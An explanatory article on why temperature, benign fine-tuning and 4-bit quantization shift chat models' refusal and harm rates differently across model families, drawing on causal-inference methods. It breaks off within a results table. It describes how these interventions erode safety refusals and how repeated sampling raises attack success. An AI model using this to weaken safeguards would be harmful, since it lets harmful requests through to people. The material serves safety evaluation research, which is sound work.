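# Why the same intervention shifts safety behavior differently across model families

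## The interventions, the outcomes and the conflicting results

Developers of chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma train them to decline harmful requests. After release, users may change the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, train it further on their own data, or compress it to fit on a laptop. Each of these interventions can change how often the model declines, and researchers have repeatedly found that the same intervention affects refusal differently in different models.

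*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports how fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) on the same grade-school maths problems changed the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer. The share fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B but rose from 9.4% to 11.2% in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), raising the temperature, a setting for randomness, from 0 to 1 increased the share of prompts about financial misconduct that drew a harmful answer from 87.4% to 90.1% in Qwen2.5-32B, but reduced it from 86.7% to 84.2% in Qwen3-8B. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that compression to 4 bits per weight raised the share of harmless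 requests refused by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The number at the end of a model's name is its count of weights, in billions. In the temperature and compression results, both models come from the same family (the models that one developer releases under one name). This is an early reason for caution about explaining such results by family.

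### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the user's request and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it picks a token that ends the reply.

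$T$ is the temperature. Setting $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature flattens them, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and a lower one sharpens them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. People also call it temperature 0, although the formula would divide by zero at $T=0$.

Suppose a reply can open only with "Sorry", at probability 0.9, or "Sure", at 0.1. The odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, so "Sure" comes up a quarter of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, so "Sure" comes up about 1% of the time.

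High temperatures also raise the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, which can make the text incoherent. Most systems therefore discard the least probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable. Most software applies the temperature before these cut-offs, so temperature can change which tokens top-p keeps. With top-p at 0.8, "Sorry" is the only token kept at $T=1$, and the model always refuses. At $T=2$, "Sorry" has a probability of only 0.75, so "Sure" is kept too.

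The first few tokens often determine whether a reply refuses, so the toy example is less artificial than it looks. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began with the same four words, "I'm sorry, but I". When they instead sampled seven models at $T=2$, between 84% and 98% of the greedy refusals remained refusals, depending on the model and the prompt set. The remainder includes replies that degenerated into nonsense.

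### Interventions that change the weights

Unlike decoding settings, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes the scores. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests paired with desired replies, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make each token of the desired reply more probable given the text before it. If the examples contain nothing about harmful requests, no part of this procedure is designed to preserve or weaken refusal.

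The side effects can still be large. Llama-3.1-8B refuses when asked how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and it began to plan the robbery. It still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, the maths problems from the opening example.

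Most such experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. A layer's weights form a large matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The experimenter chooses the rank and which layers get an add-on. As in other training, the experimenter also chooses how large each adjustment is and how long training lasts.

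Quantization reduces the precision of a model's weights without using new examples. Developers usually release weights stored in 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space because it rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. Small groups of weights share a scale that sets the size of those values. The rounding errors are small, but they affect nearly every weight.

### How developers train refusal and how researchers measure it

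A model trained only to predict internet text doesn't consistently refuse harmful requests, so developers teach it to refuse in post-training. They fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests, and often then train it on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has picked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and the chat model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

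Post-training methods vary considerably between model families. Cao and colleagues, drawing on the developers' technical reports, list supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Llama 3.1, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning for Gemma 3, and three stages for OLMo 2, the open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen3-32B went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the smaller Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were distilled from larger Qwen3 models. So even models of different sizes in the same generation of a family may have learned to refuse in different ways.

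To measure refusal, researchers send a fixed set of prompts to the model and have a judge label each reply. The judge is usually another language model, sometimes a person. Three rates come out of this:

- The refusal rate is the share of prompts in the set that the model declines to answer.
- The harm rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives the harmful content asked for. Many papers call this the attack success rate.
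- Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests.

The refusal rate and the harm rate on the same harmful requests need not add up to 100%, since a model can lecture, change the subject or answer a safer question. Cao and colleagues label such replies "deflection" and count them as safe. An intervention's shift in any of these rates is the rate after the intervention minus the rate of the starting model (the model before the intervention) on the same prompts.

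Four prompt sets recur in this literature.

- SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests across 44 categories of risk. It comes with its own judge, a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels, which decides whether a reply fulfils the request.
- HarmBench has 400 prompts, by the count in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), and serves to test deliberate attacks on models as well as plain refusal.
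- HEx-PHI consists of harmful instructions sorted by the uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. Fine-tuning studies use it often.
- XSTest is the usual test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

### Average effects and effects that differ

The terms used below come from medical trials. A treatment is something done to a unit, such as a drug given to a patient, and an outcome is what the investigator then measures. The average effect is how much the treatment changes the outcome, averaged across units. A drug can have an average effect near zero while helping some patients and harming others.

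Here the treatment is the intervention, the outcome is a refusal or a harmful answer, and the unit can be a model or a single prompt. Experimenters have an advantage over doctors because they can test a model on the same prompts both with and without the intervention, while a patient either takes the drug or does not.

Averages over models can hide large differences between them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the maths problems, and the harm rate fell by 3.7 points on average. That fall comes from a steep drop in Qwen3-4B, while the rate rose slightly in the other three. The average hides even more on XSTest, where refusals of harmless prompts, pooled over all the models in the quantization study, rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits. That pool includes both the 22.4-point rise and the 15.2-point fall.

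Statisticians speak of effect heterogeneity when an effect's true size varies from unit to unit. This variation is hard to distinguish from noise.

### Four sources of an apparent difference

Two models can appear to respond differently to the same intervention because of chance, faulty measurement or differences in how the intervention was applied, or because they really do respond differently. An experimenter has to account for the first three possibilities before explaining the difference.

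Chance affects fine-tuning results more than most people expect. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca three times, changing only the seed, and the resulting models complied with 34%, 47% and 59% of harmful requests. Across their pairs of model and dataset, compliance varied between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Anyone who trains each model only once could therefore mistake a 20-point difference between seeds for a difference between families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports the range of harmfulness scores across five similar runs on Alpaca.

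Sampling the replies also adds noise. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports that 18% to 28% of prompts changed label across seeds and temperatures in the four models it tested. The temperature result from the opening looks weak by comparison, because both shifts are under 3 percentage points and the published table gives no intervals. Qwen3-8B's harm rate falls at each step, from 86.7% to 85.5% to 84.2%, but three values are weak evidence of a trend.

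The way safety is measured can create an apparent difference or reverse one. After fine-tuning on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B answered harmful requests with largely incoherent single characters. Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used as a judge, labelled many of these unsafe, and the model's measured harm rate rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% after. Incoherent output can also be scored as safe. At a temperature of 1.6, OLMo-3-7B fulfilled none of the SORRY-Bench requests, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) attributes to degenerate text. Results also depend on the prompt set. After the maths fine-tune, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of plainly harmful requests.

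The way harmful replies are counted also affects the results. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* cites a 2024 result by Huang and colleagues that decoding settings alone can move an open model's safety rate from near zero to over 95%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a re-run of such experiments in which the harm rate from a single reply per prompt changed little across settings for Llama 2 13B Chat, and rose somewhat more with temperature for the 7B version. Very high rates appeared when the experimenters drew many replies to each prompt and scored only the most harmful one. A model that gives harmful content in 2% of its replies to a prompt has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tries. Both ways of counting are reasonable, since an attacker can try 50 times, but a comparison between models has to use the same one throughout.

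Models can receive different treatments under the same label, such as "default settings", which makes the difference easy to overlook. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the default settings include a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 for Llama 3, but a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20 for Qwen2.5. Raising both models to a temperature of 1 is therefore a larger increase for Llama, and Qwen's tighter sampling cut-off offsets part of the effect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used the recommended settings for open models and greedy decoding for closed models that had no recommendation. This doesn't affect comparisons between conditions within one model, but it complicates comparisons between models.

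Weight changes have the same problem. Kaya (2026) found in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that four-bit builds with the same number of bits per weight can affect refusal differently. The maths fine-tune from the opening is also not quite the same treatment for every model. For each model, Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported the version with the best maths accuracy among several ranks, choices of layers and lengths of training, so some models may have been fine-tuned more heavily than others. A practitioner would also pick the most accurate version, but this choice makes it harder to tell whether the models differ in sensitivity.

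The remaining explanation is a real difference in how models respond, and two studies offer good candidates. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on the same harmless English data raised compliance with harmful requests in Gemma-3-1B and lowered it in Qwen3-0.6B, although the Qwen model also got worse at harmless requests. Cao and colleagues provide a cleaner case. They fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K with an identical LoRA recipe. Compliance with harmful requests changed by only a few points in seven of the models, but in OLMo-2-13B it rose by 23 to 35 points from a baseline of 1%.

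The rise appeared with all three seeds, every model had the same training settings and test requests, and the two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers across the LoRA runs. Chance, unequal treatment and measurement error therefore seem to be poor explanations for the rise. But the study included only one OLMo model, so the result could be specific to OLMo-2-13B rather than common to the OLMo family.

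## Defining the effect and the comparison between models

The OLMo-2-13B result compares a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes. For any unit, $Y(1)$ is the outcome it would have with the treatment, $Y(0)$ is the outcome it would have without it, and the effect on that unit is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a patient who dies five days after a heart transplant. The transplant caused the death only if the patient would otherwise have lived, and nobody can observe that. Medical researchers therefore settle for averages over many patients:

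$$\text{ATE}=E[Y(1)-Y(0)] \qquad\qquad \text{CATE}(v)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid V=v]$$

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the treatment's average effect over everyone. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is its average effect among units that share some property $V$ they had before the treatment. In Hernán and Robins's example of an invented family of 20 people, a transplant has an ATE of zero, but its CATE is a rise of 20 percentage points in the risk of death for the women and an equal fall for the men.

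For refusal, $Y$ is 1 if the reply refuses and 0 if it doesn't. $V$ can describe a prompt, such as its risk category, or a model, such as its size or family.

### What copying a model makes possible

An experimenter can copy a model and treat only one copy. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a crossover trial, in which the same person takes the treatment in one period and goes without it in another. Hernán and Robins list the conditions under which such a trial shows the treatment's effect on an individual: the earlier treatment must not affect the later period, and neither the effect nor the untreated outcome may change over time. Copies of a model's weights meet these conditions more readily than people do, provided the experimenter runs them on the same software and starts a fresh conversation for every prompt. A model that runs on a company's servers may fail to meet them, since the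 company can change the model or its filters between the two runs.

Developers who work from usage logs see only one model's answer to each query. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) describes a router that sends each user's query to one of several models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse than it is. Running every prompt through both copies avoids this problem.

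A single reply is still a random draw at any temperature above 0. The stable quantity is the probability $\pi_{m,x}(a)$ that model $m$ refuses prompt $x$, where $a$ is 1 after the intervention and 0 before it. The shift for model $m$ over a set of $n$ prompts is then

$$\Delta_m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[\pi_{m,x}(1)-\pi_{m,x}(0)\right]$$

and drawing more replies to each prompt brings the estimate closer to it.

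The fine-tuning seed is another source of randomness. The three Alpaca runs of Llama-3.1-8B produced three different models, and testing one of them more thoroughly improves the estimate only for that model. The effect of the recipe on Llama-3.1-8B is an average over seeds, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

### One model, a set of models, or a new model

If four models each answer SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts 50 times, the experimenter has 88,000 replies but still only four models from which to generalize to others. The effective number of models may be smaller, since models from one family often share training data and some models learned from the outputs of others. The experimenter also can't assign family at random. Llama and Qwen models differ in many ways, so a difference in their results isn't enough to identify which of those ways is responsible.

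How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The table gives more of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results from fine-tuning on maths problems.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before and after | Harm rate, before and after | Shift in harm rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% | −18.5 |
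| Qwen3-8B | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% | +0.2 |

Someone about to deploy the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B needs to know the effect on that model, which is a fall of 18.5 points. The other three rows are irrelevant to that decision. Testing more prompts would make the estimate more precise.

A company that wants one policy for all four models needs the average effect over the set, which is −3.7 points. It should say which models are in the set, because the average without Qwen3-4B is +1.3 points. Hernán and Robins make the general point that a treatment's average effect is always specific to a population with a particular mix of the properties that modify that effect.

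A prediction for a fifth, unmeasured model should be a range, called a prediction interval. Neither −3.7 nor +1.3 is much of a guide, since the four known effects run from −18.5 to +1.8. Testing more models improves the interval's reliability far more than testing more prompts. Claims about families are usually predictions of this kind. For example, "Fine-tuning on maths doesn't harm Qwen models" covers every Qwen model, including those that nobody has fine-tuned.

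The choice of prompts needs the same care. If a fine-tune lowers refusal by 2 percentage points on blatantly harmful requests and by 20 on ambiguous ones, the overall shift is −5.6 points on a test set with 80% blatant and 20% ambiguous requests, but −11 points on an even mix. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) show in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that reweighting subgroup effects in this way gives the effect in percentage points for a new population, as long as the effect within each subgroup stays the same.

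### Whether the intervention is the same

These definitions assume that "the intervention" means one thing. Statisticians call this assumption consistency: when a unit receives the treatment, the outcome that the analyst observes is the $Y(1)$ that the analyst defined. The definition breaks down if the treatment comes in several versions with different effects. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as their example. A patient might do well under one surgeon and badly under another, so they write $Y(a,k)$ for the outcome when the patient receives treatment $a$ in version $k$. The versions cause no trouble if

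$$Y(a,k)=Y(a,k') \quad\text{for all versions } k \text{ and } k'$$

Consistency doesn't require identical treatments. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, the form of the treatment can vary as long as the variation doesn't meaningfully change the effect.

When an experimenter compares models, the version of the intervention often changes along with the model. A difference in safety behavior could then come from either, and running more trials with the same pairings would not show which.

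For example, a model whose scores were exactly twice another's would behave at temperature 2 as the other does at temperature 1. Developers don't put their models' scores on a common scale, and post-training changes how concentrated the probabilities are. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this concentration with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. They average the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) over the reply and take the exponential, so an even choice among five tokens at every step gives a branching factor of 5.

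In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that Yang and colleagues tested, post-training cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and by more at the start of the reply, where it could fall from 12 to 1.2. At 1.2, a decoding setting has very little to act on, which they offer as the reason chat models often seem insensitive to such settings. Most refusals also begin at the start of the reply, so the same temperature can be a very different treatment for two models whose branching factors differ there.

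The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raises a similar problem. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) explains that the size of a LoRA update depends jointly on the learning rate, the rank, the starting values of the two thin matrices and a multiplier on their product. Common implementations use different multipliers. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that one LoRA variant needs a learning rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's, although the variants perform about equally well once each has a suitable rate. Even when all these settings match, an update of a given size is a larger relative change in a model with smaller weights.

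Equal learning rates can still be a reasonable choice. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 for both Qwen3 and Llama, in models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Using that rate everywhere raised the loss (the error that training reduces) by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each model. Using it for both families is therefore unlikely to give either one a badly chosen rate, though their weights may still move by different amounts. Trying a range of rates in every condition also guards against a bad choice but takes more compute. The AI company Thinking Machines did this for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models in *LoRA Without Regret*.

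Differences in the text around the prompt are easier to miss. Software wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Some templates also insert a default system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Qwen2.5's template adds one if the user supplies none, but Gemma 3's doesn't, so an experimenter who sends both models only the user's prompt is giving them different text. Giving every model the same explicit system prompt removes this difference. Keeping the defaults is also defensible, since many users do, but the experimenter should then publish the exact text each model received.

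### Matching by setting or by dose

An experimenter can give every model the same setting or the same dose, meaning the same measured amount of change. There are several ways to measure the dose of a fine-tune:

- The size of the weight change is $\lVert\Delta W\rVert/\lVert W\rVert$, where the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is easy to compute and needs no prompts, but a small change to weights that matter for refusal can do more than a large change elsewhere. It also says nothing about decoding settings, which leave the weights alone.
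- The divergence of outputs is the distance between the model's token probabilities before and after the intervention. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ holds the old probabilities and $q$ the new ones, averaged over many positions in a text. It works for fine-tunes, temperature and quantization alike. The text should come from harmless conversations, because matching models on how much their replies to harmful requests change would partly equalize the outcome under study.
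- Task gain is the improvement on whatever the fine-tune was for. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for anchoring experiments to it, since people fine-tune models to make them better at something and arbitrary settings are hard to compare.

The gain in maths accuracy is one measure of the dose each model received. Accuracy rose by 32.4 points in Qwen3-8B, 26.1 in Llama-3.2-1B, 22.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 15.1 in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B had the smallest gain but the largest change in harm rate, so a bigger dose, measured this way, can't explain its larger shift.

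Task gain is a rough measure. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 13 points below the smaller Qwen3-4B. The larger model is probably not that much worse at maths, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in answer format may have lowered some scores. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how to present answers. Some models also have little room to improve. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 42.1% to 87.3% and Qwen3-4B's from 87.2% to 90.1%. Matching these two models by task gain is impossible, because a 45-point improvement like Llama's would take Qwen3-4B past 100%.

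One could set each model's temperature so that all the models have the same average entropy per token. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that this entropy rises slowly with temperature and then jumps, at a point that differs between models. They interpret the jump as a collapse in text quality. The same high temperature can therefore leave one model coherent while another produces nonsense, and matching by entropy would avoid some comparisons between the two.

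*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that raising the temperature can lower the entropy of a model's replies as a whole. Suppose the most likely first token leads to many different continuations, and a less likely one leads to a stock phrase. A higher temperature makes the stock phrase more common, so the replies can become less varied overall. Two temperatures may then give the same entropy, in which case matching models by entropy does not determine a unique temperature.

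Matching by setting is useful for predicting what will happen when users raise the temperature to 1 or follow a published fine-tuning recipe. VanderWeele and Hernan similarly allow that the average effect over surgeons may be the most relevant one for patients who can't choose their surgeon. Matching by dose is useful for testing whether refusal is more fragile in one model than in another. If a difference appears under both kinds of matching, unequal treatment becomes a less plausible explanation. If it disappears when the doses match, the setting probably just changed one model more than the other.

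The dose of a fine-tune is hard to set in advance, so the practical approach is to save each model at several points during training and plot its refusal rate against the dose. Readers can then compare the models at any dose both reached.

### How the scale changes the answer

Even when an intervention is perfectly matched across models, its effect can look uniform or uneven depending on the units. Suppose a fine-tune lowers the log-odds of refusal, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1 in each of three models. In a model that initially refuses 98% of prompts, the log-odds fall from 3.89 to 2.89, so the refusal rate falls to 94.7%.

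| Refusal before | Refusal after | Change in log-odds | Change in points | Growth in non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94.7% | −1 | −3.3 | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 59.5% | −1 | −20.5 | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 26.9% | −1 | −23.1 | 1.5 times |

The three models are equally sensitive when the effect is measured in log-odds. In percentage points, the model that started at a 50% refusal rate is seven times as sensitive as the one that started at 98%. The order reverses when the effect is measured by how many times more often each model fails to refuse after the intervention.

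The same thing happens in medicine. Colnet and colleagues discuss a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at mild and moderate risk alike. But it prevented 6 strokes per 1,000 patients in the mild group and 80 per 1,000 in the moderate group. They conclude that any claim that an effect varies between groups should name the property that divides the groups and the measure of the effect.

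The maths fine-tunes are a smaller example. The harm rate rose by 1.8 points in both Llama models, but the log-odds rose by 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.20 in Llama-3.2-1B, because Llama-3.1-8B started from a lower rate. A difference in direction doesn't depend on the scale, so the harm rate fell in Qwen3-4B and rose in Llama-3.2-1B whether the change is measured in points, ratios or log-odds.

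### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right scale for measuring consequences. If each model in the worked example received a million harmful requests, the fine-tune would add about 33,000 non-refusals in the model that started at 98% and about 231,000 in the one that started at 50%. A safety team would care about those numbers even if both came from the same shift in log-odds. Percentage points are also easy to average, because the shift over all prompts is the mean of the shifts on each prompt.

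Log-odds are more useful for asking whether an intervention acts the same way on models with different starting rates. Some fine-tunes might do this. If a reply can open in only two ways, adding a fixed amount to the refusing token's score shifts the log-odds by that amount, whatever the starting rate. Temperature, however, divides the log-odds instead of adding to them.

Statisticians disagree about whether any scale should be the default. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues on theoretical grounds that effects vary more between groups in percentage points than in ratios or odds ratios. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) replies that this impression comes from how people parameterize the problem, and that statistical convenience is a poor reason to pick a measure. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*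 (2016) notes that no general biological mechanism would keep any of these measures constant across populations. It seems best to choose the scale that fits the question before seeing the results, and to publish the rates before and after the intervention so that others can compute the other measures.

When effects are measured in log-odds, two models can also have the same starting refusal rate and the same effect on every prompt, yet differ in their overall shift. For example, two models might each refuse 74% of prompts. The first refuses every prompt with probability 74%, while the second refuses half of the prompts with probability 98% and half with probability 50%. A fine-tune that lowers the log-odds by 1 on every prompt takes the first model to 51.1% but the second only to 60.8%. The log-odds of the second model's overall rate fall by just 0.61, not 1. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility.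 Colnet and colleagues give an example in which a drug's odds ratio is about 0.17 in both men and women but 0.26 in the two groups together. An experimenter who wants to compare log-odds should therefore estimate them for each prompt separately, which requires sampling many replies to each one.

Floors and ceilings limit how much change any scale can measure. Llama-3.1-8B started with a harm rate of 5.1%, so it could not have matched the 18.5-point fall in Qwen3-4B. This limits comparisons of effect size, but it doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate rose.

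A ceiling can also hide differences between models before the intervention. Suppose one model has log-odds of refusal of 5 on every prompt and another has 10. Both refuse more than 99% of the time, so a test with a few hundred prompts would barely distinguish them. If an intervention then lowers the log-odds by 4 in both, the first model's refusal rate drops to 73% and the second's stays at 99.8%. This gap comes entirely from the difference in their starting log-odds.

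Converting refusal rates near 0% or 100% into log-odds magnifies noise, so it doesn't solve the problem. On 400 prompts, the difference between 4 and 8 non-refusals is 0.7 in log-odds, and with no non-refusals the log-odds are infinite. Prompts that the starting models refuse only some of the time are more informative, because their refusal rates can rise or fall.

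## How decoding settings change refusal, and why the direction depends on the model

Raising the temperature has little effect on a prompt that a model refuses almost every time, and a much larger effect on one that it usually refuses but sometimes answers. The toy example of a reply that opens with either "Sorry" or "Sure" shows why, and also shows why the same change can raise refusal in one model and lower it in another.

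### The refusal margin

Let $m$ be the score of the refusing opening minus the score of the complying one. At a temperature of 1, $m$ is the log-odds that the reply opens as a refusal, and the rest of this discussion calls it the prompt's refusal margin. Temperature divides both scores by $T$, so the log-odds become $m/T$:

$$P(\text{refusing opening})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ never changes which token scores highest, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore refuses every prompt with a positive margin $m$ and answers every prompt with a negative one. As $T$ rises, $m/T$ shrinks towards zero and the chance of refusal moves towards 50% from either side, so the model refuses less often on prompts it normally refuses and more often on prompts it normally answers.

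Suppose model A has a margin of 4 on 80% of the prompts and 1 on the other 20%, while model B has a margin of 4 on 60% and −1 on the other 40%.

| | Greedy | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with $m=4$ | 100% | 99.97% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Prompt with $m=1$ | 100% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Prompt with $m=-1$ | 0% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 37.8% |
| **Model A, all prompts** | 100% | 97.6% | 93.2% | 82.9% |
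| **Model B, all prompts** | 60% | 64.7% | 69.7% | 67.9% |

Going from greedy decoding to $T=1$ lowers the refusal rate by 6.8 points in Model A and raises it by 9.7 points in Model B. The same mechanism produces both changes, and only the models' margins differ. Model B's refusal rate then falls between $T=1$ and $T=2$, because its many strongly refused prompts lose more refusals than the other prompts gain. So the direction of the change can also depend on which two temperatures the experimenter compares.

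A model's greedy refusal rate isn't enough to predict whether sampling will raise or lower it. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of prompts under greedy decoding. The first has margins of 1 on the prompts it refuses and −10 on the rest, so its refusal rate falls to 58.5% at $T=1$. The second has margins of 10 and −1, so its rate rises to 85.4%. This may be relevant to the financial-misconduct results from the opening, where the two Qwen models' harm rates were nearly equal at temperature 0 and then moved in opposite directions, although those shifts were small enough to be noise.

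A small rise in temperature changes refusal most on prompts that the model refuses about 82% or 18% of the time. If $p$ is the chance of refusal at $T=1$ and $m$ is the log-odds of refusal, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the chance changes at the rate $-m\,p(1-p)$ as temperature rises. This rate is zero for a prompt that the model refuses half the time, and close to zero for one that it always refuses or always answers. A model's overall shift depends on how many prompts lie in each of these regions, and therefore on the prompt set as well as the model. The same model could refuse less at a higher temperature on blatantly harmful requests and more on ambiguous ones.

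### What the formula leaves out

Real models choose among many openings. Suppose a model's only refusing opening has probability 0.4 and three complying openings have probability 0.2 each. Greedy decoding always refuses, because the refusing opening is the single most likely token. Refusal then falls to 40% at $T=1$ and 32% at $T=2$. The formula predicts the opposite trend, with refusal rising from 0% under greedy decoding to 40% and then 45%, because complying is more likely overall and the margin is therefore −0.41. The formula works best when one refusing and one complying opening hold most of the probability.

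Sampling cut-offs turn the formula's smooth curve into a threshold. In the two-opening case, top-p sampling drops the less likely opening whenever the likelier one has a probability of at least $p$. This happens when the margin is further from zero than $1.39\,T$ with top-p at 0.8, or $2.94\,T$ with top-p at 0.95. At $T=2$, the model refuses a prompt with a margin of 4 every time if top-p is 0.8, but only 88.1% of the time if top-p is 0.95. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. It has a similar limit, which is $2.30\,T$ when the fraction is 0.1.

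For most of their models, Howard and colleagues used the developers' recommended top-p, which was 0.8 for Qwen2.5 and 0.95 for Gemma 4. Raising the temperature of both models to $T=2$ can therefore change the responses to far more prompts in Gemma, even if the margins are identical.

High temperatures also produce incoherent text. With its default top-p of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate text in 70.5% of replies at $T=1.5$ and in nearly all replies at $T=2$. Howard and colleagues therefore switched Llama to p-less sampling, which adapts its cut-off to how spread out the token probabilities are. This kept the text coherent, but it meant that Llama was sampled differently from the other six models.

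A stock refusal phrase is also only the opening of a reply, and the rest of the reply can depart from it. When Howard and colleagues sampled replies to harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding, the share that began with a stock refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at $T=1$ to 47.3% at $T=2$, but the share of coherent replies that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the replies that lost the stock phrase still refused in other words, for example by calling the request illegal.

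Estimating margins from a list of refusal phrases therefore underestimates them, and by more in some models than in others. Howard and colleagues built such a list for each model, and it missed 20.3% of the greedy refusals in Qwen2.5-7B but only 2.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Replies that open by agreeing and decline later are a much smaller problem. Howard and colleagues found 31 of these among 8,512 greedy refusals, though they capped replies at 128 tokens. Sampling many complete replies at $T=1$ and converting the refusal rate to log-odds avoids the list but takes more compute.

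### What happened in seven models at a temperature of 2

WildJailbreak is a large set of harmful and harmless prompts. Howard and colleagues used 1,000 of each and collected one greedy reply and ten sampled replies to every prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, greedy → $T=2$ | Harmless requests answered, greedy → $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% → 73.2% | 94.0% → 94.8% |
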